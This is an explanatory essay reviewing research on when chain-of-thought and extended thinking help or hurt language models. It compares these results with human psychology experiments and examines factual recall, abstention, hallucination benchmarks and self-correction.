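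The witnesses also relied on memory, whereas the model still had the first picture in its input. *Verbal Overshadowing of Memories for Fencing Movements Is Mediated by Expertise* describes two explanations Schooler has proposed for the human effect. In one, an imperfect verbal record competes with the visual memory. In the other, describing a face shifts people from seeing it as a whole to looking at its details. A model has no fading memory for its words to interfere with, but its text may still influence its answer more than the image does, or direct it to details. The results for people and models are similar but may have different causes.

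### Learning labels that have exceptions

Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder, in *The Hazards of Explanation*, had people learn which of ten vehicles were called "Dax" and which "Kez". Most of the Daxes suited cold climates and most of the Kezes warm ones, but two vehicles broke the pattern. Each vehicle also had its own colour, so anyone who memorised the colours could get all ten right. After each answer, participants learned the correct label and had seven seconds to study it. Half of them had to explain aloud why the vehicle had that label, and the other half said whatever they were thinking.

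After 15 rounds, 52% of the people who explained still hadn't got all ten right in a single round, compared with 25% of those who thought aloud. When there were no exceptions, the explainers learned slightly faster, if anything. A second experiment, about which people give to charity, also found that explaining increased errors only when the patterns had exceptions. Explaining directs attention to general patterns, and relying on a pattern led to mistakes with these vehicles.

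Liu and colleagues replaced the colours with license plates and the names with "Class A" and "Class B". GPT-4o needed an average of 2.9 rounds to learn a list when it answered directly and 12.5 when it reasoned before each answer. The average rose from 2.3 to 6.4 rounds for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 2.4 to 5.5 for Claude 3 Opus. Every earlier vehicle and its correct label stayed in the model's input, so forgetting can't explain the increase. To label a vehicle correctly the second time, a model only had to find the same plate earlier in its input.

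Reasoning did help GPT-4o in the first round, when all the vehicles were new and a rule that is right 80% of the time was useful. After that, its accuracy got stuck at about 80%, the share of vehicles that follow the rule.

Unlike with the grammars, telling the model to use a specific strategy solved the problem. GPT-4o learned 11 of 30 lists within the 15 rounds when told to focus on the license plate and ignore the rest, and 14 of 15 when told to check whether any earlier vehicle had the same plate. With both instructions, it learned every list by the second round, whether or not it reasoned. The harm therefore came from what the model wrote about, not from writing out its reasoning.

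The human experiment supports the same reading, because the people in its comparison group were also talking. It shows harm from explaining, beyond any harm from putting thoughts into words. The model experiment compared written reasoning with none. The harm in the two experiments may still have a common cause, since GPT-4o's text included attempts to find general reasons, such as whether a vehicle that drives in jungles was likely to be commercial.

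### Contradictions, tilted cups and apartments

The remaining three tasks did not produce consistent harm in models, and Liu and colleagues put this down to differences between models and people.

The statements "If it rains, the street always gets wet" and "It is raining and the street is dry" contradict each other. Khemlani and Johnson-Laird found in 2012 that people get worse at noticing such contradictions if they first have to explain how both statements could be true. In a version of the task for language models, which used one large set of sentence pairs, GPT-4o scored 53.2%, little better than chance, when it answered directly and 93.9% with reasoning. Llama 3.1 70B rose from 55.6% to 81.6% on the same set.

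Liu and colleagues suggest that the models could draw on the logic in their training data, whereas Khemlani and Johnson-Laird deliberately recruited people without training in logic. Sprague and colleagues would also expect a gain on this kind of task. But Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 73.2% to 68.2% on that set, and Claude 3 Opus from 62.7% to 58.8%, although their training data presumably contained plenty of logic too. Both had better scores to begin with, so they had fewer errors to correct and more right answers to lose.

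In the cup task, from a 1999 study by Schwartz and Black, people see a glass of water and an empty glass of a different shape. They have to say how full the second should be for both to start pouring at the same angle. People do better when they imagine tilting the glasses than when they reason about it. The problem does have a formula, though. Let a rectangular glass be w wide and H tall, with water up to height h, and at least half full. When it tilts by an angle θ, the water rises by (w/2) tan θ on the lower side, and it reaches the rim when

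(w/2) tan θ = H − h.

Two such glasses therefore pour at the same angle when (H − h)/w is the same for both, so a glass twice as wide needs twice as much empty space above the water.

Five models chose the right answer from four options 35% to 42% of the time when they answered directly and 31% to 40% when they reasoned. None of the differences was reliable, but with only 100 problems the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Liu and colleagues argue that people do worse when they reason because they lose the benefit of their feel for tilting glasses, which models don't have. That would explain the lack of harm, but not why written steps didn't help with a problem that geometry can solve. Perhaps the models could not read the measurements off the picture accurately enough to use a formula.

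The apartment task comes from Dijksterhuis, who reported in 2004 that people given 48 statements about four apartments chose better after a distracting task than after deliberating, supposedly because conscious thought can hold too little at once. In the model version, each apartment had 80 features, and the prompt described them and how much the tenant would like or dislike each one. With reasoning in words, Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved from 50% to 62% when the best two apartments were similarly good and from 81% to 95% when one was much better. GPT-4o gained 7 points on the easiest choices and nothing on the others. Llama 3.1 70B did much worse, mainly because it often failed to return an answer.

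According to Liu and colleagues, the models benefited because the statements stayed in their input, so they could choose an apartment by adding up numbers. This explains the models' results well, but the human half of the comparison is much weaker.

In *New findings on unconscious versus conscious thought in decision making*, Acker failed to reproduce the advantage of distraction with 98 students and found little evidence for it across 17 experiments. In *On making the right choice*, Nieuwenstein, Wierenga and colleagues (2015) then tested 399 students under all the conditions that supporters of the effect had recommended. The students chose the best option 58.2% of the time after deliberating and 61.9% of the time after a word puzzle, a difference that could be due to chance. Across 61 published experiments, the average advantage of distraction was 0.15 standard deviations, which dropped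 to 0.018 after a correction for unpublished results. Only small studies had found significant advantages for distraction.

When Nieuwenstein's students could take as long as they liked, they deliberated for 23 seconds on average. Nieuwenstein and colleagues think that people make up their minds while reading the statements, so what they do afterwards matters little. *A Fresh Look at the Unconscious Thought Effect* (Steindorf, Rummel and Boywitt, 2021) leaves the question slightly open, because it reports three experiments, with 822 participants in total, in which the effect appeared in the first two but not in the third.

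If deliberation doesn't reliably harm people's choice of apartment, then the models only gained from working through a sum, as anyone would have expected, and did not avoid a human weakness.

### How well human failures predict model failures

Liu and colleagues also tested whether psychology is a good guide to where chain of thought fails. They matched all 50 of their comparisons between direct answers and reasoning against 100,000 random samples of 50, drawn from 378 comparisons by Sprague and colleagues. None of the samples had as large an average loss from reasoning as Liu's set, and only 11 had as many cases where reasoning did worse.

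This is weaker evidence than it appears. The 50 comparisons come from only six tasks, and different models tend to behave alike on the same task, so the comparisons are far from independent. The pool they were compared with also included a good deal of mathematics, where reasoning helps most, so almost any set of tasks without mathematics would compare poorly with it. Showing that psychology adds something would require comparing these tasks with other non-mathematical ones, on which the usual effect is close to zero.

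Even so, losses of 10 to 20 points are far outside the usual range for such tasks, and three of the six tasks produced losses that large or larger in at least one model. I would not put much weight on the other three as confirmation of the theory, because the mismatches between people and models on those tasks may have another explanation. Liu and colleagues point out that they changed every task to suit a model. For instance, people saw each statement about an apartment for a few seconds, while the models could go back to all of them.

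The models are also from 2024. Developers have since trained models to reason at length, and this training could have taught them when a few words are enough.

### Thinking on and off in 2026

Tests from 2026 suggest that extended thinking helps models on some tasks and harms them on others. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) collected 100 questions that are meant to be easy for people but contain a trap. One asks whether to walk or drive a rental car back to an agency across the street. With extended thinking, GPT-5.4's accuracy rose from 70.7% to 74.0%, and Claude Opus 4.6's from 77.3% to 80.3%. Both models improved most on questions that depend on what a speaker means. But GPT-5.4's accuracy fell 26.7 points on questions about everyday physics, and Claude's fell 20 points on questions that depend on the scope of a word.

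Tang calls this overthinking, but the evidence for it is weak. Each category has only five questions. The paper mentions both ten runs per question and 300 answers per model, which are inconsistent, and its percentages fit 300 answers, or three runs per question. If there were three runs, the 26.7-point loss is four answers out of 15, and the overall gains of about 3 points are nine or ten answers out of 300. The paper also has no formal human baseline, so the claim that people find the questions easy rests on how the questions were designed.

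Gong, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test of theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe or want. In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, they compared reasoning and non-reasoning models on three benchmarks. HiToM contains stories with beliefs about beliefs (for example, where Anne thinks Bob thinks an object is), nested up to four levels deep. ToMATO uses conversations, and ToMBench covers a broad range of mental states. The table shows the results for two sizes of Qwen3 with thinking mode off and on.

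| Benchmark | Qwen3-8B, off | Qwen3-8B, on | Qwen3-32B, off | Qwen3-32B, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiToM | 55.8% | 48.1% | 58.6% | 68.0% |
| ToMATO | 70.5% | 64.8% | 73.2% | 71.4% |
| ToMBench | 67.4% | 72.9% | 75.4% | 77.5% |

Thinking helped both models on ToMBench and harmed both on ToMATO, while on HiToM the result depended on model size. Even where thinking helped overall, it made many right answers wrong as well as many wrong answers right. The 32B model answered 97 of HiToM's deepest questions correctly with thinking off. With thinking on, it got 39 of those wrong but answered 49 others correctly that it had missed before.

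More reasoning effort also seemed to hurt accuracy. OpenAI's o3 scored 83.8% on HiToM at its lowest effort setting and 69.3% at its highest. DeepSeek-R1's errors were concentrated in its longest responses, of about 8,000 to 10,000 characters. Gong and colleagues conclude that long deliberation makes reasoning about other minds collapse.

Some of the long responses may instead have been wrong because they were cut off before reaching an answer. The researchers limited output to 2,048 tokens wherever they could, and 8,000 characters of English is roughly 2,000 tokens. Another of their results fits this explanation. When they stopped Qwen3-8B's thinking at 1,500 tokens and made it answer, its score on HiToM rose from 48.1% to 70.6%, well above its score with no thinking. The model's reasoning seems to have helped as long as it had room left to answer. If the limit also applied to o3, it could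 have caused part of o3's decline too.

On the same benchmark, a short chain of thought raised DeepSeek-V3's score from 66.5% to 72.3% and Qwen3-32B's, with thinking mode off, from 52.5% to 64.7%. Both starting scores were lower than the same models' scores in the main comparison, so the true gains may be smaller. Some gain is to be expected because HiToM's stories follow rules. A character who leaves the room doesn't see the object move, and a model can keep track of this by writing down who saw what.

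Checking for palindromes is the clearest recent exception to the rule about known procedures. To see whether a word reads the same backwards, you compare the first letter with the last and work inwards. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3.6-27B on this task with 800 strings and four worked examples. The model got 95.2% right with thinking off and 88.6% with thinking on, a difference of about 53 errors. Gemma4-31B did equally well with thinking on or off.

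Words may be a poor medium for this task for a reason that doesn't apply to people. Tokens often contain several letters, so a model doesn't receive the letters it has to compare separately. Larni and colleagues found that models counted the letters in English words less accurately when the words took up more tokens. Without thinking, accuracy fell from 97.7% for words of one token to 46.2% for words of six or more. With thinking, it fell only from 100% to 75%. The results with and without thinking come from partly different sets of models, but they suggest that spelling a word out can help with counting. It is unclear why spelling words out would then harm one model's performance on palindromes. The same setting didn't affect Gemma4-31B on the same task, so the type of task can't be the whole explanation.

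## Recalling facts and deciding whether to answer

*Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, when asked what year Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame, answered 2019 with thinking off and 2018, the correct year, with thinking on. It is hard to see how thinking could help, because a person or a model has to remember the year and can't work it out like the price of a ball or check it like a palindrome. The reasoning trace contained no useful fact. It restated the question and described a plan to search the web, which the model could not do.

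A single example could be luck, particularly when the two answers are neighbouring years. If the effect is real, thinking may have helped the model recall a fact it missed when answering directly. But a model can also get more answers right by attempting questions it would otherwise have declined, and then it will usually also get more wrong.

### Stored facts that a direct answer misses

Gekhman and colleagues compared Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B with thinking off and on. They used 1,000 questions from SimpleQA-Verified, a corrected set of difficult short questions, and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, a set of questions built from fixed templates. Nearly all of the 2,000 questions ask for a single fact.

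The researchers sampled up to 100 answers per question and calculated pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is right. If c of n sampled answers are right, then

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k answers drawn from the sample are all wrong. A model that gives the right answer twice in 100 attempts has a pass@1 of 2%, a pass@10 of 19% and a pass@100 of 100%. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while large values of k detect facts that the model produces only rarely.

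Thinking raised pass@k in all three models on both sets of questions, and its advantage often grew as k increased. The advantage should have shrunk if thinking only made already likely answers more likely. For Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified, thinking nearly doubled pass@k at some values of k. The weaker models gained most, which suggests that they had more stored knowledge that they could not recall without thinking.

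Pass@100 is a generous measure, though, because someone with the answer key has to pick the right answer out of the hundred. A user who asked for a date and got 100 different years would be no better informed. Thinking might also make a model's guesses more varied, which would raise pass@100 without improving recall. Gekhman and colleagues reduced that risk in EntityQuestions by choosing questions with many possible answers. Ordinary accuracy, which is not open to the same objection, also rose. Gemini 2.5 Flash went from 20.6% to about 27.9% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 45.7% to about 56.9% on EntityQuestions.

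The gains do not seem to come from breaking questions into parts. SimpleQA-Verified labels about 10% of its questions as multi-step or requiring reasoning, and these benefited no more than the rest, although there were too few for a precise comparison.

### Meaningless filler and related facts

To test whether the content of the reasoning matters, the researchers replaced each trace with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, then had Gemini 2.5 Flash generate a new answer. This filler raised the model's accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions.

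A single "Let me think." in thinking mode helped less than the repeated version, so the length of the text matters as well as the mode. The extra tokens let the model do more computation, even though they record no partial results. On SimpleQA-Verified, the benefit grew until the filler reached about 2,048 tokens and then declined.

For a single answer, filler produced most of the gain from thinking (5.6 of about 7.3 points on one test and 9.7 of about 11.2 on the other). Some of that gain may come from the mode itself. But with all values of k considered together, no amount of filler matched the real traces, so their content must contribute too.

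The real traces listed candidate answers, described searches or recalled related facts, and rarely contained a derivation. Gekhman and colleagues compare this recall of related facts to a process in human memory that Collins and Loftus proposed in 1975, in which thinking of one concept makes related ones easier to retrieve. To test the idea, they had a language model extract the facts from each trace and remove any that restated the question or gave away the answer. Gemini did considerably better with the remaining facts than with meaningless text of similar length, even with thinking off.

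In one example, Gemini was asked to name the tenth king of Nepal. With thinking off, it answered Jitari Malla. Given a list of the other kings from its own trace, it correctly answered Birendra, and given filler instead, it named the seventh king. The list may have helped the model recall the answer, but it also let the model rule out nine candidates. The researchers removed only statements that explicitly tied the answer to the question, so some lists may still have mentioned the answer in another context. Either elimination or such a mention would make related facts look more helpful to recall than they are.

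### False facts along the way

Listing related facts before answering is a plausible strategy for factual questions, provided the facts are true. Gekhman and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash use web search to check each fact in its own reasoning traces. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of traces with only correct facts led to a correct answer, compared with 26.4% of those with at least one false fact. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

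These gaps exaggerate the harm from false facts, because an obscure subject leads to both false facts and wrong answers. The researchers therefore compared traces with and without a false fact for the same question, using only questions with at least ten of each. They plotted each question's accuracy with a false fact against its accuracy without one, and the fitted lines had slopes of 0.84 on SimpleQA-Verified and 0.86 on EntityQuestions. If the SimpleQA-Verified line passed through zero, a question answered correctly in 50% of traces without a false fact would be answered correctly in 42% of traces with one.

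Even that conclusion may be too strong. Accuracy, on the horizontal axis, is only roughly estimated from ten traces, and random error in that variable flattens a fitted line, so the slope would fall somewhat below 1 even if false facts did no harm. The false facts were also the model's own errors rather than ones inserted by experimenters, so a trace containing one may differ from the others in ways that would have led to a wrong answer anyway.

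Keeping only the reasoning traces that recalled facts and got them all right would raise accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 56.9% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions. But this requires checking every fact, and anyone who can do that on the web could usually look up the answer instead.

### Turning thinking on and making it longer

Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) reached an apparently opposite conclusion in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*. They tested 14 reasoning models on SimpleQA, on a set of questions like those people commonly look up, and on FRAMES, which requires combining several facts. They told most of the models to answer only when sure and otherwise reply "I don't know". To lengthen the reasoning, they raised the effort setting or the token budget, or inserted the word "Wait" whenever a model tried to stop.

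Longer thinking rarely raised accuracy consistently. The two Gemini 2.5 models were the clear exceptions, mainly because their smallest budgets had cut their reasoning short. OpenAI's o4-mini generated more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at high effort as at low effort, with almost no change in accuracy. With longer thinking, the share of SimpleQA questions answered wrongly rose by 9 percentage points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini, more than 15 for GPT-5 mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI. It fell for a few models, including Grok-3 mini.

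However, these studies compared shorter with longer thinking, whereas Gekhman and colleagues compared thinking with none. Zhao and colleagues did too, comparing little or no thinking with a low thinking setting. The table gives their SimpleQA results, with the last two columns calculated from the others.

| Model | Right, off → on | Wrong, off → on | Declined, off → on | Right among questions attempted, off → on |
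|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1% → 41.4% | 24.5% → 14.9% | 55.4% → 43.7% | 45% → 74% |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.0% → 22.1% | 82.4% → 40.6% | 2.6% → 37.3% | 15% → 35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6% → 22.4% | 29.1% → 48.1% | 58.3% → 29.5% | 30% → 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0% → 25.9% | 37.5% → 46.3% | 39.5% → 27.8% | 38% → 36% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8% → 3.3% | 77.1% → 30.0% | 19.1% → 66.7% | 5% → 10% |
| Qwen3-14B | 4.0% → 3.4% | 48.6% → 33.1% | 47.4% → 63.5% | 8% → 9% |

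The two papers agree more than their titles suggest. With an average of 477 reasoning tokens, GPT-5 gave twice as many correct answers and fewer wrong ones. When Zhao and colleagues made it think ten times as long, a score combining its overall accuracy with its accuracy on the questions it attempted stayed at about 52%. Filler text also stopped helping Gemini beyond a certain length. A moderate amount of thinking seems to be enough for a model to recall most of what it can.

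On SimpleQA, the two Qwen models got no more questions right with thinking on. They gave far fewer wrong answers, but only because they declined more questions. Thinking had raised Qwen3-8B's score by about four points on TriviaQA, where the model could already answer half the questions without it. SimpleQA asks about much more obscure facts, most of which the model probably never stored.

Claude Sonnet 4's results are harder to interpret because turning thinking on also changed the prompt, which then told the model to use its whole token budget.

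### Right and wrong answers can rise together

Gemini 2.5 Flash got more questions right with thinking on and also got more wrong. Let R be the share of questions a model attempts and q the share of those attempts that are right. Then

share right = Rq, and share wrong = R(1 − q).

If a model attempts more questions with the same accuracy on those it attempts (q), the shares of all questions it gets right and wrong both rise. With thinking off, Gemini attempted 41.7% of the questions and got 30.2% of those right. With thinking on, it attempted 70.5%. If q had stayed the same, it would have got 21.3% of all questions right and 49.2% wrong. The actual figures were 22.4% and 48.1%, so nearly the whole change is what one would expect from answering more often.

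Thinking may still have helped Gemini recall some answers. If Gemini had previously declined the questions it was least likely to get right, its accuracy on attempted questions should have dropped once it attempted them. Its accuracy did not drop, which could be because thinking helped it recall some of those answers or because it had declined questions rather indiscriminately with thinking off. We can't tell which from the totals, or from pass@k, which counts a newly recalled fact and a newly attempted question in the same way.

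To compare the two changes, suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −λ. Thinking then changes Gemini's average score by 0.098 − 0.190λ, which is positive only if λ is below about 0.52. Thinking therefore helps Gemini in a pub quiz with no penalty for guessing, but makes it worse at answering questions about drug doses, where a wrong answer can do serious harm.

Longer thinking also changes the number of false answers mainly by changing how often models answer. On SimpleQA, 95.0% of gpt-oss-20b's new false answers at high effort were to questions it had declined at low effort. Grok-3 mini gave fewer false answers when it thought longer, but 93.1% of the ones that disappeared became abstentions, and the rest became correct answers.

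The first of these figures shows where most of the additional errors come from, but it doesn't show that longer thinking avoids turning correct answers into false ones. A model might decline 70 questions in 100 and answer 5 correctly. If longer thinking turned abstentions and correct answers into false answers at the same rate, 93% of the new false answers would still come from abstentions, because the model had so few correct answers to lose.

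Some of gpt-oss-20b's traces suggest how an abstention at low effort becomes a false answer at high effort. When asked what year a computer scientist had become a fellow of an AI society, the model considered several years at low effort and then abstained. At high effort, it guessed 2005 early on, generated text supporting that guess, and gave it as the answer, although the correct year was 1993.

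Asking models to answer only when sure changed the number of false answers more than longer thinking did. With thinking on, Qwen3-8B answered 30.0% of SimpleQA questions wrongly when Zhao and colleagues included this request and over 90% when they removed it. It can't have lost many correct answers by complying, since it answered fewer than 10% of questions correctly without the request. But the same request made GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 decline more than 80% of questions, so the researchers left it out for those two. An instruction to be careful can change how often a model answers, though the change may be much larger or smaller than the user wanted.

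Taking a majority vote over 15 separate answers also reduced false answers in all five models that Zhao and colleagues tested this way, again mainly through abstention. For Qwen3-8B on SimpleQA, 96.7% of the false answers that the vote eliminated became "I don't know".

### A limit on what thinking can recover

Zhao and colleagues also derive a limit on how accurate a model can become by thinking alone. They consider arbitrary facts, which nobody can infer from other facts, such as a stranger's birthday. Let A be the correct answer, equally likely to be any of m candidates. Let M be the trained model, T all the text it generates, and B its final answer.

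The argument uses two quantities from information theory. The entropy H(A) measures uncertainty about A and equals log m when all m candidates are equally likely. The mutual information I(A; B) = H(A) − H(A | B) measures how much knowing B reduces that uncertainty.

First, the correct answer can affect the model's text only through training. Once training is over, each new token depends on the model, the preceding text and chance, and the final answer depends on the text. No stage can contain more information about A than the one before it, so

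I(A; B) ≤ I(A; T) ≤ I(A; M).

Next, let e be the probability that the final answer is wrong, counting an abstention as wrong. Someone who sees B and wants to identify A can first ask whether B is correct, which resolves at most log 2 of uncertainty. If it isn't, which happens with probability e, at most log m remains. Therefore

H(A | B) ≤ log 2 + e log m.

Subtracting both sides from H(A) = log m gives

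I(A; B) ≥ (1 − e) log m − log 2.

Here 1 − e is accuracy, and I(A; B) can be no larger than I(A; M). Rearranging gives

accuracy ≤ (I(A; M) + log 2) / log m.

The right-hand side does not depend on the length of the reasoning. If the model attempts a share R of such questions, its share of wrong answers is R minus its accuracy, which is at least R minus the same limit. If the model answers more often while its accuracy stays at the limit, it must give more false answers.

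Suppose there are 1,024 candidate answers, which makes log m equal to 10 bits, and the model has stored 3 bits about the correct one. Its accuracy can't exceed (3 + 1)/10, or 40%. If it attempts 90% of such questions, it must get at least 50% of all the questions wrong. The limit is loose, because it allows 10% accuracy for a model that has stored nothing, while guessing would succeed only about one time in a thousand.

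The proof is sound but explains less about the experiments than it may seem to. Nobody has measured I(A; M) for these models, so we don't know how close any of them is to its limit. GPT-5 with thinking off must have been far below its limit, since a few hundred tokens doubled its accuracy. The later plateau might be the limit, or the model might stop finding facts it has stored. Many real questions also contain clues, such as a surname that suggests a nationality. Zhao and colleagues extend the result to candidates with unequal probabilities, where a model can do well by guessing the most likely one.

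The limit is also consistent with the pass@k results. Picking the right answer out of 100 requires the answer key, which is an outside source of information about A, and the proof covers only what a model can do by itself. On this account, thinking can help a model recall more of what it learned in training, but cannot add to that knowledge.

Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-5 mini on hard research questions and found that thinking longer helped only when the model had a search tool. With search, longer thinking raised its accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and reduced its false answers from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without search, the model used nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens, but its accuracy did not change and its false answers rose by more than 10 percentage points.

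### Questions with no answer to find

Recall can't help a model with invented subjects, so questions about them test only whether it recognises that it should not answer. For *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) generated more than 60,000 plausible names for things that do not exist, such as "levamisole dermatitis" and the "Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival". They recombined parts of real names and discarded any result that appeared in a collection of 2.3 trillion tokens of text. A model that gives any information about such a subject is hallucinating, unless the subject is real but missing from the collection.

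At low effort, whether gpt-oss-20b abstained depended heavily on the form of the question. It failed to abstain 4.1% of the time when asked whether an invented term existed, but 72.7% of the time when asked where it was discovered or took place, which assumes that it exists. The model seems to have had the information that would justify declining, but the second question did not lead it to use that information. Checking first whether the thing exists would be a natural specific strategy here.

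More thinking reduced these failures. At medium effort, gpt-oss-20b's failure rate fell from 72.7% to 43.9% on the "where" questions and from 54.8% to 41.0% on questions about meaning. On SimpleQA, however, the same model gave more false answers as its effort increased. One possible reason for the difference is that a trace about a real person contains plausible details that support a guess, while a trace about an invented term contains fewer. But the figures for gpt-oss-20b cover only responses that reached a final answer, and the model ran out of tokens more often at medium effort. If it ran out mainly on questions it would have got wrong, excluding those responses accounts for part of the improvement.

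Jung and Gonen also report that reasoning models hallucinated more than non-reasoning ones. But the models they compared also differed in training, and Gemma 3 12B, a non-reasoning model, did worse than all the reasoning models on most types of question. The models that most often declined questions about invented subjects also tended to decline more questions about real ones. Of 64 abstentions that the researchers inspected, 11 included a false statement about something related.

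A model can also lack an answer because the evidence it has been given is incomplete. In *HalluWorld*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026) gave models long records of computer commands and their output, then asked 529 questions about the records. About a fifth of the questions tested whether the model recognised the limits of the evidence. The table shows accuracy at different levels of thinking.

| Level of thinking | GPT-5.5, all questions | GPT-5.5, limits of evidence | Claude Sonnet 4.6, all questions | Claude Sonnet 4.6, limits of evidence |
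|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.4% | 80.8% | 79.2% | 58.7% |
| Low | 94.9% | 77.9% | 80.3% | 64.4% |
| Medium | 94.1% | 76.9% | 82.2% | 63.5% |
| High | 96.6% | 84.3% | 83.9% | 61.5% |
| Highest | 95.3% | 78.6% | 86.2% | 64.4% |

Liu and colleagues suggest that reasoning interferes with GPT-5.5's ability to abstain, because on questions the record could not answer, the model did worse at three of the four thinking levels than with no thinking. But there were only about 105 of these questions, so the drop from 80.8% to 76.9% amounts to roughly four answers. Claude did slightly better with thinking. It is safer to conclude that thinking helped a good deal with the questions the record could answer and made little difference on the others.

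The contrast is clearest in the chess part of the benchmark, where a model can work out every answer from the position or the list of moves. GPT-5.5 got 48.3% of those questions wrong without thinking and 0.3% wrong with it. But thinking did not help with every derivable question. In a simple grid world, Claude Sonnet 4.6 made more errors about the consequences of actions as its thinking increased. Its error rate rose from 19.7% without thinking to 27.1% at the highest level, while GPT-5.5's stayed at around 25%.

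Thinking also seems to make models less hesitant when they judge text they didn't write. Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested five Qwen3 models on *HaluCheck*, their benchmark in *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*. With thinking on, the models were better at finding and correcting false details in real passages. They also labelled fewer descriptions of invented people and things "uncertain" and more of them "false", which raised their scores because "false" was always the correct answer. But because this part of the test contains only invented subjects, it can't show whether the models became better at recognising them or just more willing to call something false. Web search generally helped more than thinking did.

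### Better reasoning and factual reliability

Gemini 2.5 Flash's extra false answers fit a widespread suspicion that making models better at reasoning makes them less reliable about facts. In *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 58 sources for evidence of this trade-off and found that none established it. They required a comparison in which one specified change, with everything else held the same, improved a model's reasoning and lowered its factual reliability.

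Many of the comparisons that suggest a trade-off are between different systems. For example, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B made more false statements in long answers than some non-reasoning models, but they were also trained differently and gave a different amount of detail. Training methods matter too. Yu and colleagues describe a comparison of 12 pairs of systems in which all four that learned from worked examples before reinforcement learning improved on both factual tests, while the three trained by reinforcement learning alone got worse on TriviaQA.

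Data from Zhao and colleagues come fairly close to the evidence sought in the survey. Turning on thinking in Gemini 2.5 Flash raised its accuracy on FRAMES, where questions need several steps, from 16.9% to 32.8%. On SimpleQA, the same change raised false answers by 19 points but also raised correct answers, so whether factual reliability fell depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. FRAMES also tests recall, so it is not a clean measure of reasoning. Yu and colleagues say their result leaves the question open, and it is not evidence that no trade-off exists.

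### What people bring to a news headline

The nearest evidence for people comes from experiments in which they judge news headlines, largely from what they already know. Bago, Rand and Pennycook found in 2020 that time to deliberate reduced people's belief in false headlines but not in true ones. That is a better result than most models got from longer thinking.

Headlines are easier to judge in one respect, because they are rarely arbitrary facts. A reader who has never heard of the event may still know enough about politicians, medicine or the law to find it implausible. Pennycook and Rand found that people who scored higher on the Cognitive Reflection Test were better at telling false news from true, according to the review *Determinants of individuals' belief in fake news*. The relationship depended on how plausible the headlines were, which suggests that reflective people treat extreme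 implausibility as a sign that a story is false.

People need to know what usually happens to notice that a story is implausible. Deliberation gives them a chance to compare a headline with that knowledge, much as a reasoning trace gives a model a chance to retrieve related facts. But if a false headline reports something ordinary, such as the resignation of a mayor in a distant town, people, like models, cannot make up for the missing information by thinking longer.

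The link with test scores is only a correlation. People who score well may also know more about the news, which would help them even if they judged every headline at a glance. The experiment by Bago and colleagues avoids this problem because its participants judged headlines before and after deliberating.

Psychologists also disagree about how far people use reasoning to defend their own side (motivated reasoning). If people did this consistently, the best reasoners should be no better, or even worse, than others at judging political headlines. Pennycook and Rand found that the best reasoners were better at judging headlines whether or not the headlines suited their politics. *Distractions, analytical thinking and falling for fake news* lists several studies that support this finding and several others that suggest motivated reasoning or may conflict with the finding.

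Memory can also mislead people, because headlines, true or false, tend to seem more accurate to those who have seen them before. *An initial accuracy focus reduces the effect of prior exposure* reports that this effect was smaller when people had thought about accuracy the first time they saw a headline. That instruction changed what people did when they first read the claim, whereas someone told to think carefully only later has to separate what they know from what merely feels familiar.

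In four experiments in *Reliance on emotion promotes belief in fake news*, researchers told some people to judge headlines by reason and others to judge them by emotion. Three of the experiments also had a group given neither instruction. Testing whether advice to be rational helps requires that group, because a difference between the other two could arise entirely from emotion making judgements worse. The finding in the paper's title is therefore not evidence that telling people to use reason improves their judgements.

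The change that mattered most in models was whether they answered at all, and experiments that require people to give a verdict on every headline also can't measure that. The closest human result is from Koriat and colleagues, who found that writing down a reason against their own answer made people's confidence more realistic but hardly changed their accuracy. If they had been free to decline, they might have given fewer false answers without knowing any more.

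## Criticising and correcting one's own answer

A person or a model can also answer first and look for mistakes afterwards. Developers usually build this as a loop in which the model writes an answer, critiques it and revises it, perhaps more than once. To benefit from the loop, the model has to recognise when an answer is wrong, find the error and correct it. It also has to leave right answers alone, especially if few of its first answers are wrong.

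### Gains that depended on the answer key

By 2023, several papers had reported that models improved substantially when they criticised their own work. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) found that two well-known methods had used the correct answers to decide when to stop, so the model revised only its wrong answers and could not spoil a right one. They repeated the procedure with the answer key and without it; revision without the key is called intrinsic. The table shows accuracy after up to two rounds.

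| Model and test | First answer | Revised, with answer key | Revised, without answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K (arithmetic) | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA (closed-book facts) | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 43.0% |

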